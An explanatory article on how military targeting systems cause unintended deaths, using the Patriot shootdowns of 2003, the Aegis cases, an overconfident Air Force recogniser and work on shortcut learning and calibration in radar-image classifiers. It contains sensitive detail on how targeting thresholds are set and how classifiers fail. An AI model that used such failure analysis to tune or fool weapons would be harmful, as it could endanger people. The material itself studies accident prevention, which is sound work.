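# How autonomous military decision systems cause harm without malice, and how to screen for it

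## Harm without malice in military decision systems

Armed forces use computers to find and rank targets and, with some weapons, to attack them without a further human order. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s. Weapons triggered by their own sensors are much older, and states agreed rules for contact-triggered sea mines in 1907. Such systems have been involved in deaths that nobody intended. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, examines both events. This section explains how a system that works as designed, run by people who mean no wrong, can keep choosing the wrong targets.

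### From sensor to strike

An attack has five steps. A sensor first detects something, such as a radar echo, a warm shape or a telephone signal. Software or a person then identifies it by assigning it to a class such as "missile" or "airliner". Next, software or a person decides whether to attack an object of that class in that place. The fourth step is engagement, the use of a weapon against that particular target. The last is assessment, when people work out what the weapon hit. An early mistake carries through the later steps because they rely on the label, not the object. If the assessment is poor, nobody discovers the mistake, and the next attack repeats it.

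In military doctrine, this path is part of a larger cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may trace back to a target list that someone approved long before.

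An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile". The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need AI. The ICRC includes mines, the close-in guns that protect ships, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

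A decision-support system recommends actions but does not operate weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) places these systems in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a standard military model of decision-making. The software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, then generates and ranks courses of action, and a human formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun explain that when an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

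How much protection that extra step gives depends on how carefully the person checks. Blanchard and Bruun warn that with enough speed and enough trust in the machine, the operator becomes a passive approver and the software is in effect an autonomous weapon. Some equipment changes category depending on its mode. The Patriot, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires.

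The law of armed conflict places three duties on attackers. Under distinction, they must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under precaution, they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC told the UN that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that the system itself cannot. This is demanding with an autonomous weapon because the commander must judge in advance every strike it might make while active. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave a group of experts two years to draft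 an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

### What counts as harm without malice

Harm without malice is death, injury or damage that a system causes to people or things nobody involved wanted to hit, while its parts work as designed. The nearest established term is "accident". *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident as a failure with unintended and harmful results for humans, and a failure as a loss of intended function. US policy uses the term "unintended engagement".

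Engineers often use the word "failure" only for code that does not meet its written requirements. *Machine Failing* recounts how the US Navy could, in that sense, report that the software of the destroyer John McCain had performed properly, although the ship had hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors had died. Later investigations did find problems with the navigation software. A targeting system can also meet every requirement and still kill the wrong people if the requirements are wrong.

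The definition excludes three related cases. In sabotage, an enemy who intends harm hacks the system or feeds it false signals. In a deliberate unlawful attack, the commander intends the harm and the system only carries out the order. Random breakdowns, such as a corroded fuse or a snapped cable, involve no bad intent, but they affect one weapon at a time, and maintenance or a spare part fixes them.

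The concern is systematic error, a flaw in the design that every copy of the system shares. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives a harmless example, citing a retired Air Force general. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers on all eight shut down. The date line is on every map, but the software had never been tested crossing it, and no number of test flights over the continental United States would have revealed the fault.

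People make mistakes too, but their mistakes tend to differ from person to person. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake in the same way, while a fleet of identical weapons might. Shared errors also weaken safeguards. Suppose two checks each miss a wrong identification one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. But if both rely on the same faulty radar track, they can both miss it one time in ten, which is no better than a single check.

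The error can do more damage the longer the weapon can act on it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw and mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target.

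### The price of each mistake

Even perfect engineering leaves a choice to make, because identification is rarely certain. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike and H the cost of wrongly holding fire, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Striking is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. Striking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W < pH, which rearranges to

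p > W/(W + H).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed enemy (W = 9, H = 1), the threshold for striking is 0.9. If the weights are reversed (W = 1, H = 9), it falls to 0.1. For an object with a 30% chance of being hostile, the first weights give an expected loss of 6.3 for striking and 0.3 for holding fire, so the machine holds fire. The second weights give 0.7 and 2.7, so it strikes. The sensor, software and evidence are the same in both cases, and both choices are rational. But with the second weights, the machine attacks every object that scores just above 0.1, even though about nine in ten of them are harmless, and it does this without any malfunction.

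Either setting can be reasonable. H can stand for many lives. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. There is reason to let a battery that guards a base against missiles fire on weak evidence, and to require stronger evidence before a drone fires over a town. It is dangerous to reuse one system's threshold in the other, or to use a threshold without asking where it came from. Engineers seldom write down W and H. They set a threshold t, perhaps because it gave good results in trials, and this implies the ratio W/H = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 treats killing a civilian and missing an enemy as equally bad, whether or not anyone has said so. UNIDIR makes the general point that design choices reflect the designers' values, including how much risk they consider acceptable.

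The rule depends on an accurate p. Suppose a system reports 0.95 for a group of objects of which only 60% are hostile. That exceeds the cautious threshold of 0.9, so the system strikes, with an expected loss of 3.6 per object, compared with 0.6 for holding fire. A strict threshold therefore does not protect against overconfident estimates. Much of the evidence needed to estimate p may also come from outside the sensor. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. According to Scharre, the satellites had detected sunlight on clouds.

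The machine could also wait and look again. If another look would settle the matter, waiting is the best choice as long as the expected loss from the delay is smaller than that from either firing or holding. For the 30% object under the second set of losses, that limit is 0.7. A designer who gives the machine only "fire" and "hold" removes the option closest to the duty of precaution.

The formula shows the assumptions behind a given setting, but it is not a legal test. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the law on attacks, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, and the ICRC holds that such judgements cannot be reduced to numerical values. Proportionality does not justify a low threshold either, because it concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target and does not permit attacking the wrong target.

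Errors can also have other sources. The objective may reward something other than what the designers wanted, so the system scores well by behaving badly (specification gaming). The data may leave out conditions that occur in war. The model may learn the wrong rule from good data, or its confidence scores may be higher than its accuracy justifies. The mix of traffic may change, which changes the share of real targets. The human reviewer may click to approve without really checking. Two systems that each work well alone may also fail when used together.

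### Whether such accidents are avoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer, known as normal accident theory. It holds that serious accidents may be rare but are inevitable, over a long enough time, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

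Scharre applies the argument to weapons and counts the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as normal accidents. In his account, war makes the problem worse because an enemy looks for weak points. Better testing and training lower the risk but cannot remove it, so Scharre wants a human in the loop wherever possible, mainly to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

High reliability theory is more hopeful about preventing accidents. *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019) recounts how, in the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that ran high-risk systems with very low error rates, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, learn from small errors, let the people on the spot respond to surprises, and back up one safeguard with another. UNIDIR, following the political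 scientist Scott Sagan, compares this theory with normal accident theory and shows that they disagree on nearly every point. For example, high reliability theory holds that backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts, while normal accident theory holds that they add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking. Safety also does not always come first in war. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator watch a weapon and stop it.

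Both theories are limited as guides to a particular weapon. Saying that accidents are "inevitable over a long enough time" does not give their rate, and Scharre concedes that designers often cannot predict it, so a commander cannot use the theory to judge whether next month's deployment is acceptable. Carrier crews have a good record, but they do the same dangerous work every day and see at once when it goes wrong. Air-defence crews in the first week of a war have no such practice against real targets. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators is enough when the weapon acts largely out of their sight.

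*Machine Failing* argues that both camps start too late, after the weapon has entered service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that mattered for safety were made in the concept stage, before most operators had any say. This fits harm without malice, because a badly chosen threshold can cause harm without a freak chain of events or a careless crew. The Patriot failure at Dhahran fits too. The system's software lost timing precision when the computer ran for long periods. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. Asking a few crews how long they left it on would probably have changed their minds.

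## Patriot air defence and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at the screens. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. During those weeks, an American pilot also attacked another battery after its radar locked on to the pilot's jet. Patriot batteries destroyed eight, and probably all nine, of the Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success.

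### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The Patriot crew checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which sends a radio signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply, but received none. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

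The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so it sent no encrypted reply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, though loading it would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and never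 had the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly jet on its way home.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how the system's designers treated its human operators, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure probably deserves more weight, since the inquiry had access to American witness statements. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited briefly, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Ministry did not state which mode the battery was in, but it described the crew as launching the missile.

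### The F-16

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the battery was preparing to fire. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile first, disabling the battery without injuring anyone. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

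It is unclear how the Patriot computer had classified the jet. StrategyPage (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, and that the software apparently picked up the F-16's IFF signal and recognised the aircraft. If that is right, the identification equipment worked, the crew made no decision, and the system did not fire in automatic mode. However, this is a single report with little detail, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the battery was about to shoot.

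### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire. In *Patriot Wars*, a memoir of 35 years' work on the system, Hawley (2017) explains how this precaution failed on 2 April.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target, and each report made the other units more confident.

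According to the official summary, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's more precise account, the officer in charge there ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

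The accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the computer had misclassified the jet, and in 2017 that it had followed a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In the 2017 account, there was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* describes a mechanism that could connect the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory. If this happened here, the reports that seemed to confirm one another may have had a single cause. The official summary, as the Post relays it, mentions no IFF fault on White's jet. A correct IFF reply might not have helped if the "missile" was a separate track from the jet's.

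*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had travelled with the battalion, found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working. Riggs's Army sources said the crew saw a missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position. One button would have displayed the track's speed, which distinguishes a missile from an aircraft, but the launchers fired before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery got the same false label for the second F/A-18, along with an order to launch. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The sources are unnamed, but if they are right, this is the most useful comparison in the episode, because a little more time and one extra check saved an aircraft.

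### Why the settings looked sound

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard was designed for different conditions from Patriot's, since almost nothing at that altitude is friendly and a single miss could be catastrophic. Once an officer had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer largely controlled it.

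Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off, so that a person authorised each shot. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The results looked good, and in Hawley's judgement the Army was complacent about the automatic mode after the war. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system.

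The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because a narrow definition could miss a weapon that intelligence officers had overlooked, and that weapon would destroy the battery's radar and perhaps kill its crew. A broad definition adds very little risk when few friendly aircraft are nearby, and IFF was supposed to filter out those few.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in Iraq, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for every engagement. This ratio matters because the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, the proportion of real targets among everything the system looks at.

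Suppose the system labels every real missile correctly and wrongly labels a fraction f of friendly flights as missiles. With M missiles and F friendly flights, the share of alarms that are false is

fF / (fF + M).

Suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, a rate invented for illustration. Over the 41,000 flights in the Iraqi case, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine for real missiles, so about 31% of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. An alarm would be right only 69% of the time, well short of the 90% that a cautious weighing of the possible harms would require. In a war with 900 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce 0.1 false alarms on average, or one in about 9,000 alarms, and a crew that trusted the label would almost always be right.

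Test engineers who score the system on each friendly flight would report the same 99.99% accuracy for both wars. To learn how often an alarm is wrong, someone has to combine that figure with the expected traffic in each new theatre.

The true numbers could be better or worse than in the illustration. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq launched six more missiles, which Patriot crews ignored because of where they would land. Counting those as real alarms lowers the share of alarms that were false to about 21%. But Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks. With 200 of them and 15 real missiles, 93% of alarms would have been false, and only the crews' scepticism would have prevented many more launches. Each sortie could also be sighted many times. With some 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of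 friendly aircraft in the millions, so even one error per million could kill someone.

The base rate also explains how two very different figures can describe the same record. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but two of the US batteries' 11 engagements were fratricides. That 18% rate prompted the Army's own assessment. *Machine Failing* also counts the F-16, which makes it three in 12, or 25%. Both percentages are rough because there were so few engagements, and one fewer mistake would have lowered the Army's figure to 10%.

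### What the Army already knew

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, was worried by what he called "absolute trust in automation", and in 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had come to have it. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate tasks, and users adopt the result, without due regard for its effect on human performance. Operators are left with whatever tasks were not automated. Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

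Hawley reports that a series of earlier operational tests had revealed the misclassification, that software upgrades did not fully fix it, and that crew training did not reflect the findings. *Machine Failing*, quoting Scharre, says operational testing had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that many exercises had also shown the poor performance of encrypted IFF, and it remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

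Warnings also came from the field. Hawley mentions reports of near misses in the 1991 war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later said it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. In the months before the invasion, a battery in Jordan was getting false missile tracks, but an Army briefing that Riggs cites found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs saw a contractor's employee burst into a command post, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

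The tests had checked the software adequately, but Hawley found that none had checked whether operators could catch the computer's wrong labels, as the Army relied on them to do. Such a test would need real crews, dense friendly traffic, a few aircraft with failed IFF and a battery cut off from its headquarters. Testers would count how often the crew fired at friendly aircraft and how often it let a real missile through.

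### How far crews trusted the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley presents substantial evidence of it among Patriot crews. The prevailing culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills", and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

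This evidence was still gathered after the event by people who knew the outcome. We cannot tell from the 2003 record whether crews trusted the computer too much or lacked time or information. An experiment would show matched crews the same tracks with and without the computer's label and compare their errors. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make its own check, an IFF interrogation, but the jet's equipment had failed, so the result agreed with the computer. Given what the crew could see, firing was not obviously unreasonable.

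The Army's next operational test, in 2006, suggests that the problem went deeper than one bad culture. By then the Army had rewritten much of the software and was trying out a larger command post, on the view that two people in a van could no longer do the job. Crews still shot at friendly aircraft far too often, and false tracks and lost connections still made those mistakes more likely. But Hawley's team had warned beforehand that the test unit was poorly prepared, so we can't tell from the result how crews with good training would have done with the same equipment. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the existing standard provided. Even so, the request to release that version contained the usual assurances that all was well.

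### Four explanations

Poor training is the easiest explanation for military inquiries to reach. It fits the battery that waited and the British finding that crews had practised against generic threats but not against false alarms. It explains the Tornado shootdown less well, because the Patriot crew had followed its rules, and *Machine Failing* questions whether more experienced operators could have done much better with so little time and information.

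Automation explains the shooting down of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person could influence a decision already in progress, so an order to get ready became an order to fire. But automatic firing cannot explain the Tornado case if, as the British inquiry says, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. In both cases, the aircraft was wrongly labelled and there was a reason to act on the label at once.

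The Defense Science Board put much of the blame on missing links between air-defence systems. It found that a Patriot battery could be very much alone on the battlefield, as the one that shot down the Tornado was. The battery that killed White had links, but they carried the error from one post to another and made it look confirmed. More links help only if they bring in independent information, such as an aircraft's own report of its position.

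*Machine Failing* traces the problem back to the way the Pentagon buys software. In the "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements first and contractors build to them, so operators can comment only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway. This buying process is the best explanation of why known faults stayed in service for years. The evidence for the study's remedy is weaker, because its one success story is flight-planning software that Air Force programmers patched within hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A mistake in that software could strand a plane but would not fire a missile. *Machine Failing* also acknowledges that the false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown would have been hard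 to discover during development.

These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because each accounts for a different part of what happened. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) studies the Tornado shootdown with a method that looks for places where a controller's picture of the situation no longer matches reality. The mismatch here was that the battery treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, at a time when faulty equipment was often the cause.

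### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis combat system does a similar job at sea, tracking and classifying aircraft and missiles, and it can automate the sequence up to firing. Its operators work as a team in a ship's combat information centre, and the Army's larger command post of 2006 used a similar arrangement. If Patriot's only problems were too few people and too much trust in the system, Aegis crews should be much less likely to shoot down the wrong aircraft.

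The Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing. The crew reported it as descending, like an attacking fighter. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, since relying on the system's data would have saved the aircraft.

*Machine Failing* blames the design of the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued loudly for showing the direction of change, without success. Track numbers may also have misled the operators. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to a US Navy jet that was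 landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending aircraft. Sea trials were unlikely to catch such problems, because crews could often guess when and where a test target would come from.

The Defense Science Board's remedy for Patriot, more operator involvement and control, will therefore work only if operators can learn, in the time they have, the one fact that separates a friend from an enemy. For the F/A-18 that fact was speed, and for the airliner it was the change in altitude.

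### The shootdowns since 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, and its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening, and faults in the ship's IFF had gone largely unrepaired for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date IFF displays among those faults.

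The screens labelled the jets "unknown". The crew thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they were expecting Houthi missiles, so they decided the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. They also wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew made the misidentification themselves, whereas in 2003 the Patriot computer had labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. After the first report that the ship had fired, almost five minutes passed before the strike group's watch officer gave any order to stop.

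Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of forceful challenge on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention automation. Equipment clearly mattered too, since The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that $55 million was later spent correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy blacked out many of the investigators' conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell how they weighed the equipment against the crew.

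Much less is publicly known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. "Air defences" could mean a ground battery like Patriot, but unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* believe that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, a pilot was at the controls, and the case may have little to do with automated classification. No investigation findings appear to be public.

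On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. The pilot ejected and survived. According to the Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026), the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Its full investigation is still under way.

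## A US Air Force target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described how an experimental program for recognising missiles had failed a test. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* first reported his account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its digest of 13 December. Simpson said the program at first performed well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then switched to a sensor used to look for several missiles from almost straight above. The program was then right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

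The Air Force does not appear to have published anything more about the test. The model, the images, the number of trials and the accuracy under the original conditions are all unknown. The 90% is only the program's confidence, and Simpson did not say whether it was an average over all answers. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the 25% accuracy occurred "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which change caused the low accuracy.

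### How a classifier picks up the wrong clue

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. It does so much harm because of how a classifier learns. Engineers show a network a correctly labelled image. The network turns the pixels into one score per class, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the right class scores a little higher next time. After many rounds, the network responds to whatever patterns best separate the classes in those images. The procedure doesn't mark which pixels belong to the missile. If every picture of a launcher comes from one desert range and every picture of a lorry comes from a car park, sand separates the two classes as well as the launcher does.

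Engineers usually hold back some of the pictures for testing, but the launchers in those pictures stand on the same sand, so a network that relies on the sand will score as well as one that relies on the launcher. Holding back more pictures only makes the misleading score more precise.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much recognition depends on the background in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. On MSTAR, a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, a modern network scored 99.1%. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that the background in MSTAR helps identify the vehicle.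 The newer ATRNet-STAR set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, has the same weakness.

Shaya also trained the network on two of the ATRNet-STAR scenes and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back pictures from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Hiding most of the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. That recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, but the background may account for more of the loss, because about two-thirds of the area left visible was still ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, and the typical vehicle's box was only 45.

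Changing the angle, with nothing else deliberately varied, can lower accuracy as much as Simpson reported. Shaya kept the number of training pictures fixed and tested at angles missing from them. Accuracy was 83 to 89% at the training angle, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the data set, also found that angle mattered more than the radar's frequency band or polarisation.

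The most worrying result for targeting came from uneven training data. Shaya trained the network on pictures at the test angle for 30 vehicle types, but the pictures of the other ten were all taken 45 degrees away from that angle. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures at the test angle. The network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. If an army has thousands of overhead pictures of enemy launchers but hardly any of local milk tankers, its software could label the tankers as launchers.

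### What 90% confidence means

A classifier's confidence usually comes from a formula called softmax, which turns the class scores z into shares that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

With scores of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus", the confidence in "launcher" is about 94%. This figure reflects only how far "launcher" is ahead of the other classes on the list, which has no entry for "none of these". It does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set. If sand raises the launcher's score, it also raises the confidence.

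A recogniser is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. To check this, testers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. The figures below are invented, but their totals match Simpson's.

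| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 70 points |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 65 points |
| 75% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 35 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.1 × 35 = 65 points. A commander who permitted strikes only above 90% confidence would accept the 60 predictions in the top row, 45 of which would be wrong.

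A network that is well calibrated in the laboratory may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports digit-reading networks with a calibration error of 1.5% on familiar kinds of image and 16.2% on an unfamiliar kind. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) links such overconfidence to accidental patterns in the images, which also lower accuracy.

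### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a detector that failed by missing people. It came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The programme aimed to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Business Insider reports that the DARPA team spent six days training the detector with Marines. Eight Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it undetected, and it detected none of them. According to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and another carried branches and pretended to be a tree.

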